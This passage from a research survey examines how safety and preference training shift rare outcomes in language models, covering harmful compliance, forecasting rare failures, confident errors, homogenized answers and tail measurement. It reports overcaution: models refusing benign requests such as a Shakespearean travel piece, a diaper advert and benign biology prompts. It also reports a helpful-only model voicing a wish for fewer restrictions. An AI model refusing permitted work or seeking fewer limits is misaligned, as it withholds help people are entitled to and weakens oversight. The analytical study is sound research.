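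A likely reason is that developers now filter pretraining data for safety, and may include conversations in which an assistant refuses. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) did something similar by adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On one set of harmful prompts, this cut the base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to between 1.0% and 2.9%, before any fine-tuning. A modern base model is therefore a poor stand-in for a model without safety training, and comparing it with the finished assistant may understate the total effect of safety measures.

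Comparing refusal rates can also overstate how much training reduces harm, because a model can fail to refuse without giving usable help. A base model may ignore the request, repeat it or write nonsense. Suppose a base model refuses 48% of harmful requests and gives usable help in a tenth of its other answers, so that about 5% of all its answers are harmful. If the assistant refuses 90% but gives usable help in nine-tenths of its other answers, 9% of its answers are harmful. The assistant gives harmful answers more often, despite refusing more, because post-training has also made it better at following instructions. Measuring the reduction requires scoring the content of both models' answers.

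*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The cause is unclear because the model's developer has not published its training recipe, but post-training evidently doesn't remove harmful answers unless developers train specifically for that.

### Forecasting failures in a much larger deployment

A developer may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of the later requests from the earlier ones. For each test request, they estimate the probability $p$ that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be informative even if no such answer ever appears. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest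 scores:

$$\psi_n \approx c + d \log n$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. Extending the line to a larger $n$ gives the forecast.

For example, suppose that one test request in 100 has a harmful-answer probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on this line it shrinks by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold. The forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the worst request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests could easily produce no harmful answers, even though its results can be used to forecast that the worst request in 100,000 will fail about once in 60 attempts.

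Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with a language model writing up to 100,000 versions of each. When they used 900 versions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

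Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without drawing any samples. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. The main tests included two Claude assistants and their base models, but the headline results combine all four, so they don't supply the missing evidence on base models.

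The method assumes that test requests resemble later ones, and it can fail badly when they don't. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast the probability that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that a test set can miss a rare kind of request entirely. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, so the line will describe only ordinary prompts, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100.

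Safety training could make this problem worse, since developers train against the kinds of request they already know. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that lowering every prompt's score by the same factor leaves the forecast just as misleading. They instead fine-tune the model so that its highest scores fall on the predicted line, and block updates that would do this by making a prompt riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new prompts and lowered the worst-case risk.

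### Confident errors become more common

Post-training can also make a harm more frequent. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and called a wrong answer a confident error if the model's confidence was at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

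| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share of confident answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training, partly because the models gave two to four times as many confident answers overall, and partly because a much larger share of those answers was wrong. A wrong answer to a trivia question does little damage, but confident errors are more dangerous in systems where a person checks only the model's uncertain answers, because they would go unchecked.

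Huang and colleagues also counted confident errors at each stage of Tülu 3's training and found 63 for the base model, 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. SFT quadrupled the number before preference training more than doubled it. In a second model family, built on Mistral, the number fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is misleading because the SFT model answered in full sentences, whose many interchangeable words lower the average token probability.

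The exact multiples are unreliable. The paper gives the increase for Qwen3-8B as 35.4 times in one place and 10.0 times in another, and accuracy falls after post-training in one set of results but rises in another. The direction is more reliable, because each of these comparisons shows a large increase. Chat formatting explains only part of the increase. Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models bare questions, and the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models.

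Harmful compliance may appear only after thousands of attempts, but a confident error is usually the model's standard reply. In ten further samples at a temperature of 0.7, the model repeated the same false answer for 68% of the confident errors.

Huang and colleagues propose limiting how far DPO can push the chosen answer's probability above the rejected one's, with a tighter limit where the reference model is uncertain. After eight passes through the preference data, there were 1,559 confident errors with this limit and 2,409 with standard DPO. After one pass, the counts were much closer, at 1,591 and 1,630, so the method mainly prevents the damage from training too long.

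### Legitimate requests that models refuse

When a model refuses a legitimate request, the user loses every answer it might have given, including the best ones. Some refusals are absurd. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a safety-focused model, SafeLM, that refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. It also refused to design a diaper advertisement, and its stated reason was that it couldn't help with anything about children's products.

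Biology is a harder case because the same knowledge can help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 141 research prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set have the same framing and differ only in biological risk, which is benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for both research and harm). It also includes 15 other prompts that a model should refuse.

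The *RefusalBench* results page lists nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. These models also refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the benign prompts. If a model received 1,000 benign biology requests for every dangerous one, the lower rate would mean refusing about 30 legitimate requests for each dangerous one it stopped, and the higher rate would mean refusing more than 900.

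This range is good evidence that a model can refuse flagrantly dangerous requests without refusing most legitimate biology. It is weaker evidence that the permissive models are as safe as the stricter ones, because 15 prompts are too few to reveal rare failures, and a model that refuses nearly everything may also refuse subtler dangerous requests. The rates also don't show whether a model refuses the same prompts every time. If it refuses different ones on each attempt, a researcher can get an answer by asking again.

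Refusal rates also vary by topic. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of those for specialised advice. The requests came from potentially harmful categories, so many refusals were probably right. Still, refusing a request for advice is more likely to deprive the user of something valuable than refusing one about a violent crime.

Models may refuse a request merely because its wording sounds dangerous. A small test, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, asked four models from Anthropic and Google to rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made some of them refuse more often, although the task had not changed. A reward that penalises anything resembling a harmful request would produce this pattern, and many of the wrongly refused requests would come from people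 who study dangerous subjects for protective reasons.

### Narrower answers on permitted topics

Safety training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives when it accepts a request, which a user is less likely to notice than a refusal. The model might agree to write a villain, for instance, but make every villain secretly kind. A test of over-refusal would count each story as a success, and a reader who saw only one might not suspect that anything was missing.

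*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an early study of such narrowing, compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with Meta's chat version. Each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, nearly all women, and covered six types. Its reviews were almost all enthusiastic, while some of the base model's were negative. A company testing the product idea would probably learn more from a well-argued complaint than from another recommendation.

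The chat model also varied less on a neutral subject. Mohammadi had each model complete "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity in wording between completions was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, whose completions fell into four groups.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the price of debiasing", but the experiment can't show that safety training caused it. Meta's reward combined scores for helpfulness and safety, and the chat model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Nothing about Grace Hopper calls for caution, so the similar biographies could just as easily come from that imitation or from rewarding a helpful style. Mohammadi also measured the variety of the outputs but not their quality, and some of the base model's invented customers may have been odd rather than useful.

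Models trained only for helpfulness, without refusals, offer a closer comparison. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 was more willing than the original to express unorthodox political views. This suggests that refusal training can affect opinions even on topics that neither version refuses to discuss. The helpful-only version also sometimes said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. Another helpful-only model, Jinx, suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users. Removing refusals thus brought back some unusual answers along with some harmful ones. But a model's willingness to state an unorthodox view doesn't show that the view is good. Training a model to stop refusing may also have effects of its own, so the comparison doesn't show what the model would have been like if it had never learned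 to refuse.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* calls the question of how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous "understudied", but a fairly simple experiment would answer it. A developer would train the same SFT checkpoint twice, with the same prompts and KL penalty, rewarding only helpfulness the first time and both helpfulness and safety the second. Readers would then rate a large sample of answers to requests that both versions accept, without knowing which version wrote each answer. If the best stories or hypotheses were rarer in the version also trained for safety, the safety reward would be responsible. If they were equally rare in both versions but more common in the original checkpoint, preference training in general would be responsible, and removing the safety reward would not restore them.

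## How to measure both tails on comparable terms

To find out whether preference training affects both tails alike, researchers need to measure how often the same model gives excellent and harmful answers before and after that training. They can count outputs that appear at least once in several thousand draws. For rarer outputs, they have to extrapolate or reweight, and either method can miss the most unusual ones. Excellence is also harder to count than harm, because few judges can recognise it reliably.

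### Counting excellent and harmful answers

To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers would contain at least one of them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use the formula

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

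where the fraction is the share of groups with no correct answer. They then average over problems. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ looks equivalent but gives results that are too low. If the true success rate is 1 in 200, pass@100 is 39%, while the shortcut with 200 samples averages only 33%.

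The pass@k formula works for any yes-or-no outcome. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply it to mathematics, programming and harmful requests. For a single problem, though, even an unbiased estimate can be far off. If a model answers correctly 1 time in 200 on average, a sample of 200 answers has a 37% chance of containing no correct ones. The pass@100 estimate is then zero, but it would be 50% if the sample contained one correct answer.

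The chance of missing an output of probability $p$ in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% at about $n = 3/p$. So if an output never appears in $n$ draws, its probability is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. No finite sample can show that the probability is zero, as Qu points out, so a claim that training has eliminated an output should state the number of draws.

Measuring a change takes many more samples than seeing an output once. The last two columns of the table give the number of answers needed from each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

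| Rate before training | To see one | To detect a tenfold drop | To detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 11 million | 50 million |

A computer can check 500,000 proofs, but having people read 500,000 stories is impractical. Pooling answers across prompts reduces the number needed per prompt, but not the total. It also makes the table's figures optimistic, because excellent answers may cluster within a few prompts. For example, 50 excellent stories that all come from three prompts provide evidence about only those prompts.

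Temperature also complicates the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that one small model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given a single attempt and at 0.8 when given 100. Someone searching for a good answer can choose the temperature, so a fair test of the valuable tail would use each model's best setting, chosen on separate problems. Harm to ordinary users depends on the temperature the developer chose for the product. A study of both tails should therefore report results at each model's best temperature, at its product temperature, and at a temperature shared by all the models.

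### Extrapolating from a small sample

The pass@k formula can't be used when $k$ is larger than the number of samples. To estimate pass@k beyond that point, Kazdan and colleagues assume that success rates vary across problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the observed counts and calculate pass@k from it. They also take most of their samples on the hardest problems, since these determine pass@k at large $k$. When they tested forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem, their method was the most accurate. A common alternative, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, sometimes predicted that more than 100% of problems would be solved.

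The forecast depends on the shape of the curve near zero, where data are scarce. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure success rates below 1 in 10,000, and that if the beta distribution has the wrong shape, even unlimited sampling may not give the right answer. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover a system that learns from its failed attempts.

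Yes-or-no counts ignore how good the best answer is. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, predict the expected best score of $N$ answers from a much smaller sample. They keep only the top-scoring share of the sample, such as the top 10%, and calculate its mean $\mu_{\text{top}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{top}}$. In the form used in their later paper, *What should post-training optimize?*, the prediction is

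$$V_N \approx \mu_{\text{top}} + \frac{c_N - \lambda}{\sqrt{\delta}}\;\sigma_{\text{top}}$$

Here $c_N$ is the expected largest of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, and $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are the mean and variance of the top share of that curve. For the top 10%, $\lambda$ is 1.755 and $\sqrt{\delta}$ is 0.411, so with $N = 1{,}000$ the constant in front of $\sigma_{\text{top}}$ is about 3.6.

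The formula assumes that the highest scores follow a bell curve, though the rest can have any shape. As evidence, Li and colleagues drew 5,000 scores for each of two partly written solutions, and a bell curve fitted the top 20% of both sets very closely. They plotted nine more cases with similar results. All eleven cases come from one small Llama model working on AIME problems. The scores come from a reward model, so the evidence concerns the tail of the reward, which may differ from the tail of actual quality.

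Under this assumption, the prediction error grows only slowly with $N$. But the assumption fails if the best answers are different in kind from the rest. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is brilliant and scores 8, while the others follow a standard bell curve. A sample of 100 contains no brilliant answer 90% of the time, and the formula then predicts that the best of 1,000 answers will score about 3.2. The true average is about 6.25. If training eliminated every brilliant answer, the true average would fall to 3.2, but the prediction would usually stay the same. Extrapolation can detect when a model's good answers become slightly better or worse, but not when it loses answers that never appeared in the sample.

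In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate how heavy the upper tail is for each prompt instead of assuming a bell curve. Their method can adapt to more shapes, but it too relies on the sampled answers. They warn that reward models often overestimate quality at extreme scores, so part of the tail may be scoring errors.

### Following base-model answers through training

Researchers can also use importance sampling, which the previous section applied to harm, to measure excellent answers. If training has made these rarer, they can draw answers from the base model, have experts pick out the excellent ones, and compute the probability of each under the base model, $a(y)$, and the trained model, $q(y)$. The average of $q(y)/a(y)$ over the excellent answers estimates the trained model's overall rate of excellent answers divided by the base model's.

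Suppose the experts find four excellent answers. Three are a hundred times less likely after training, and the fourth is eight times more likely. The average ratio is about 2, so excellent answers have become about twice as common overall, but the median is 0.01, so most of them have nearly disappeared. The average is enough for someone who needs any one good answer, but someone who wants a variety of good ideas should also look at the median.

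The method's main weakness is that it can't find excellent answers that only the trained model gives. On one planning puzzle in the study by Cheng and colleagues, for example, only the trained model succeeded, so the method would have had no base-model successes to reweight.

A better design draws half the answers from each model and shuffles them before the experts read them. To estimate the trained model's rate, each excellent answer then gets the weight

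$$\frac{q(y)}{\tfrac12 a(y) + \tfrac12 q(y)}$$

and the weights are added up and divided by the total number of answers. For the base model's rate, $a(y)$ replaces $q(y)$ in the numerator. No weight can exceed 2, so a single answer can't dominate the result. Angell and colleagues similarly blend the model under test into the model they sample from, so that it can produce everything the tested model can.

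Reweighting works poorly for long texts because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the trained model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability just 1% lower, that exact text becomes about 23,000 times less likely. Yet the model may still produce the same proof as often as before, in different words. Reweighting therefore suits short answers with few natural wordings, such as a hypothesis stated in one sentence.

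Models that reason before answering present another problem. The probability of their final answer is a sum over every reasoning text $z$ that could precede it:

$$q(y) = \sum_z q(z)\, q(y \mid z)$$

Nobody can compute this sum in full. Researchers can sample some reasoning texts and average $q(y \mid z)$, but if only a few unusual lines of reasoning lead to the answer, a small sample will usually miss them and give an estimate that is too low. Many companies also hide their models' reasoning and token probabilities, so outside researchers have to count outputs directly.

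### Scoring known breakthroughs

Another approach is to take ideas whose value is already established, such as a celebrated proof, and compare the probability the model assigns to them before and after training. Researchers then don't have to search samples for brilliant answers or judge which ones qualify.

Contamination makes it hard to use famous proofs as test cases, because they appear many times in pretraining data and a base model may give them a high probability from memory. If that probability falls after preference training, the model may only have become less likely to recite memorized text. A fairer test would use breakthroughs that appeared after developers had collected all the training data, including the data for post-training.

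Each breakthrough would also need an ordinary result for comparison, from the same field and period and rewritten in the same style. If training lowers the probability of both by the same factor, the likely cause is a change in how the model writes. A larger drop for the breakthroughs would suggest that training makes the ideas themselves less probable.

Even then, the numbers could be hard to interpret. The probability of a 200-token statement might fall from $10^{-80}$ to $10^{-90}$, but no search would find that exact wording in either case. Giving the model everything up to the key step and scoring only that step would be more useful. This test is easier than discovery because somebody has already chosen the right path up to that point.

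### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct final answer through wrong reasoning, and often will if given enough attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) tested models on a set of probability problems that had only 30 different correct answers among them. The base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. Random guessing among the 30 answers would be right at least once in 100 attempts about 97% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would still produce at least one correct answer on 64% of the problems.

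For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on models that improve by training themselves, leaves multiple-choice questions out of its pass@k tests. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32. That range is too low for measuring rare outputs, since 32 attempts have only a 3% chance of including a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

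Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if the model's success rate exceeds a threshold. On unfamiliar probability problems, the base model beat the trained models at very low thresholds, but its score had fallen sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%. This pattern could reflect guesses or real solutions that the model finds once in 100 attempts. A threshold can't tell these apart, so it would remove much of the valuable tail along with the guesses.

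Reading the solutions is slower but more informative. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on GSM8K problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the base model did so on 5 of 6 and the trained model on 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these rare successes, though the AIME samples are tiny. Lucky guesses are largely avoided in tasks where programs must pass many tests or a computer checks proofs line by line.

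### Measures of difference and judges of quality

Most studies of variety compare numerical representations of whole answers, called embeddings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these comparisons match human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and later for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and at 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was too low to distinguish from zero. Matching answers sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation with the ratings of meaning, 0.61.

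Form also affected people's overall ratings after the researchers controlled for meaning. This is a serious gap for poetry, where much of the value lies in the form. Two proofs may also use the same concepts in a different order, and only one may work.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Between 2024 and 2026, the average embedding distance between different models' answers fell by 10%, which suggests that the models were converging, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that embeddings alone can exaggerate how alike models are becoming.

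None of these measures shows whether an answer is good, so a study of the valuable tail also needs a judge. If the judge shares the reward model's preferences, it will undercount the good answers that training suppresses. Suppose a sample of 10,000 answers taken before training includes ten excellent answers of a familiar kind and ten of an unusual kind. A sample of the same size taken after training includes eighteen familiar ones and two unusual ones. A judge that recognises every familiar one but only a fifth of the unusual ones will count 12 before training and about 18 after. The measured number rises by about 50%, although the true total is still 20 and most of the unusual answers are gone.

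A judge that wasn't used in training can give quite different results. In *What should post-training optimize?*, one training method beat another on 78% of prompts when scored by the reward model used in training, but on 61% when judged by a different language model. The second comparison used a single selected answer per prompt, so chance probably accounts for some of the gap. The second judge may also share some of the first one's preferences, because many models learn from similar data.

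As with rare harm, a judge with a low error rate can still produce more false positives than correct finds. If one answer in 10,000 is excellent and the judge wrongly labels one in 1,000 as excellent, about ten of every eleven answers it selects will be mistakes. Experts can read the selected answers and remove these. Estimating how many excellent answers the judge rejected is much harder. If experts read 3,000 rejected answers and find no excellent ones, the rejected pile could still contain one in 1,000, ten times the assumed overall rate. A more practical check is to hide some excellent work by people among the model's answers, rewritten to match their style, and see how much of it the judge selects.

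### Why a valuable answer needs someone to recognise it

A harmful answer can do damage the first time it appears, even if nobody notices, whereas a brilliant hypothesis has no effect unless someone recognises it. Angell and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of one harmful answer per million queries, a service that handles a million queries a day would produce about one a day.

Chen and colleagues measured how much performance can drop when good outputs aren't recognised. Their programming model solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts and a set of tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the program with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the benefit of 100 attempts was lost because this method often failed to pick a working program when there was one.

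The difference between the two tails isn't absolute. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon also has to tell a working method from a plausible mistake. A team that reads its model's answers before using any of them can discard the harmful ones, but no one can do that when an AI agent acts without review.

A small example shows how these factors interact. Suppose that training lowers the rate of excellent answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the rate of harmful ones from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A team draws $N$ answers and recognises a share $\rho$ of the excellent ones. It succeeds if it recognises at least one, and further finds add nothing. With $v$ for the rate of excellent answers, its chance of success is $S = 1-(1-\rho v)^N$. Every harmful answer does the same amount of damage, so with $h$ for the rate of harmful answers, the expected number of harms is $hN$. The two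 models are equally useful when the cost of one harm, measured in units of the value of one success, is

$$C^* = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{N\,(h_{\text{before}} - h_{\text{after}})}$$

If one harm costs more than this, the trained model is the better choice.

| Answers drawn | Excellent answers recognised | Success before training | Success after training | Break-even cost of one harm |
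|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 63% | 9.5% | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | one in ten | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | all | about 100% | 99.995% | 0.000005 |
| 100,000 | one in ten | 99.995% | 63% | 0.04 |

With 100,000 answers and a perfect checker, a tenfold loss of excellent answers hardly matters, because the search still almost always finds one. A system that searches for formal proofs is roughly in this situation. If the checker recognises only one in ten excellent answers, the same loss cuts the chance of success by more than a third. The break-even cost of a harmful answer is still low, because drawing 100,000 answers from the original model produces ten harmful ones.

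If the team can stop 99% of either model's harmful answers before they do damage, every break-even cost is multiplied by 100. In the second row it rises to 86, so the team should prefer the original model unless one harm is more than 86 times as bad as the discovery is good. The best model for a closed, carefully filtered search may therefore differ from the best model for the public.

### An experiment on one model family

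To measure both tails, researchers could extend the experiment proposed in the previous section, in which a developer trains one SFT checkpoint with and without a safety reward. Adding a third version, trained only to imitate the preferred answers, would separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of seeing more good ones.

For the valuable tail, researchers could prompt the SFT checkpoint and each of the three trained versions for one-sentence hypotheses on 500 recent scientific problems, with 100 answers per problem. If one in 1,000 answers from the SFT checkpoint is excellent, its 50,000 answers will contain about 50 excellent ones, just enough to detect whether training halves that number. A generous automatic screen might pass the best 5%, or 2,500 answers per model. Experts would then read all 10,000 without knowing which model wrote them. That is a lot of work, but not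 unreasonable given that Bao and colleagues persuaded thousands of scientists to rate hypotheses. Researchers could also hide human hypotheses, some of them unusual, among the answers before screening to estimate how many good ideas the screen rejects. They could run a parallel test on formal proofs to see what happens when good answers can be recognized almost perfectly.

To measure the harmful tail, the researchers would word each harmful request in several ways and score the content of the answers. Even 50,000 harmless answers in a row would show only that the average rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 17,000, so measuring rarer harm would require importance sampling.

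Researchers should fix the prompts, the sampling settings and the definition of "excellent" before training begins. Qu recommends fixing measurements in advance and reporting how many apparent successes turn out to be false. The main result for each tail would be the factor by which its rate changed, with a margin of error that accounts for clustering by prompt.

The researchers should also track rare answers that the experts consider merely acceptable. If these become rarer by the same factor as the equally rare excellent ones, training is probably penalising unusual answers in general. If the acceptable answers become rarer by a much larger factor, the excellent ones must be earning some reward for their quality, even if they have also become less common.

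## Whether methods for preserving variety keep the valuable tail

Several training and sampling methods increase the number of different good answers a model gives, and a few also improve the best answer in a large sample. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and molecule design. Studies usually compare a new method with standard training, not with the model before training, so they can show that the method loses fewer good answers than standard training does, but seldom that it loses none. Researchers rarely measured harm, which is a serious gap because many of these methods make rare answers in general more common, and harmful answers are among the rarest.

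### Flattening the probabilities of whole answers

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the proposal by Slocum and colleagues to give the two parts of the KL penalty separate coefficients, starts from the identity

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = H(q, a) - H(q)$$

Here $H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$ is the entropy, and the cross-entropy $H(q,a) = -\sum_y q(y)\log a(y)$ is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds improbable. SPL keeps $\beta$ for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, $\gamma$. The quantity to maximise and its optimum are

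$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] + \gamma H(q) - \beta H(q,a), \qquad q(y) \propto a(y)^{\beta/\gamma}\, e^{r(y)/\gamma} \propto q^*(y)^{\beta/\gamma}$$

where $q^*$ is the optimum of standard preference training. Setting $\gamma = \beta$ gives $q^*$ back. A larger $\gamma$ flattens it, as if someone had raised the temperature to $T = \gamma/\beta$ for whole answers.

Raising the ordinary temperature flattens each token choice separately, so a long answer has hundreds of chances to go wrong. SPL leaves the ranking of whole answers unchanged, so nonsense stays near the bottom. In chat tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, most SPL answers made sense at $T = 11$, while a DPO model's answers were nearly all nonsense once the ordinary temperature exceeded 1.5.

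Slocum and colleagues tested whether the extra variety is useful by sampling 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder set. The table shows the percentage of the hardest GSM8K problems solved at least once.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1 | 1.4 | 16.9 | 48.8 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 16.4 | 54.1 |
| SPL, $T = 1.1$ | 1.2 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
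| SPL, $T = 1.2$ | 0.9 | 12.5 | 43.1 |

On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL at its better setting solved 9.6 percentage points more than DPO with 128 attempts, but sampling the DPO model at a temperature of 1.1 produced more than half of that gain. SPL's remaining lead is at most eight or nine problems, and probably fewer, since the hard group is only part of the 200. On the hardest MATH problems, SPL's better setting was $T = 1.2$, which solved 31.9%, compared with 30.6% for DPO at a temperature of 1.1.

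Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The experiment also has no results for the SFT model that DPO and SPL both started from, so we can't tell how much of that model's coverage SPL kept.

Flattening makes rare answers more common whether they are good or bad, and the rarest gain the most. In the earlier three-answer example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a brilliant answer that the reward model underrates, SPL would change how common the two rare answers are as follows.

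| | Brilliant answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard optimum | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 9 billion |
| SPL, $T = 1.2$ | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 200 million |
| SPL, $T = 2$ | 1 in 120 | 1 in 96,000 |

At $T = 2$, the brilliant answer becomes over 100 times as common and the harmful one nearly 100,000 times as common. A million such requests would produce about ten harmful answers, where standard training would almost certainly have produced none. A developer might accept this because the harmful answer is still very rare. Slocum and colleagues' main experiments measure chat quality, mathematics and calibration, but don't test for harmful answers.

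### Extra reward for rare good answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, raises the reward only for rare answers that are already good. MARA picks a common good answer $z$ as an anchor and gives every other good answer $y$ just enough reward to catch up with it:

$$\tilde r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{a(z)}{a(y)}$$

If a correct proof is 100 times rarer than the textbook proof and $\beta = 0.1$, the rare proof gets a bonus of 0.46, which makes both proofs equally common at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

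This fixes the imbalance that standard training carries over from the reference model, but developers still have to decide which scores count as good. In the three-answer example, the underrated brilliant answer scores 0.5 and the ordinary one scores 1. If the cut-off is 0.8, the brilliant answer gets no bonus and its probability stays at 1 in 14,000, but lowering the cut-off to 0.4 raises that to 50%. MARA is a good way to represent many acceptable answers, but it is poorly suited to favouring the best one. If the reward model scored the brilliant answer fairly, at 2, a model with standard training would give that answer 99.6% of the time. MARA would reduce that to 50% because it treats all answers above the cut-off alike.

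A harmful answer that scores below the cut-off gets no bonus, but one that the reward model wrongly scores above the cut-off gets a larger bonus the rarer it is. If training samples such an answer, it could become as common as the standard reply.

Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling divides each sample's reward by the share of its group that has the same outcome. In a group of 16 answers, suppose 12 use one correct solution, one uses another, and three are wrong. Each of the 12 gets a reward of about 1.33 and the single one gets 16. Both solutions earn the same total, so the common one no longer gets a larger update just for being common. In their idealised model, each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward.

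The test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence. Each puzzle has a finite list of valid hypotheses, so researchers can count the share that a model finds.

| Share of valid hypotheses found | GRPO | With inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

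These are large gains in distinct correct answers, a closer measure of the valuable tail than variety alone, but they depend on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit in the causal task. The best found 43.9%, the figure in the table, and the worst, with groups of four, found 17.6%, barely more than GRPO. There are no results for the model before training, so it may have easily found some of the hypotheses that GRPO missed.

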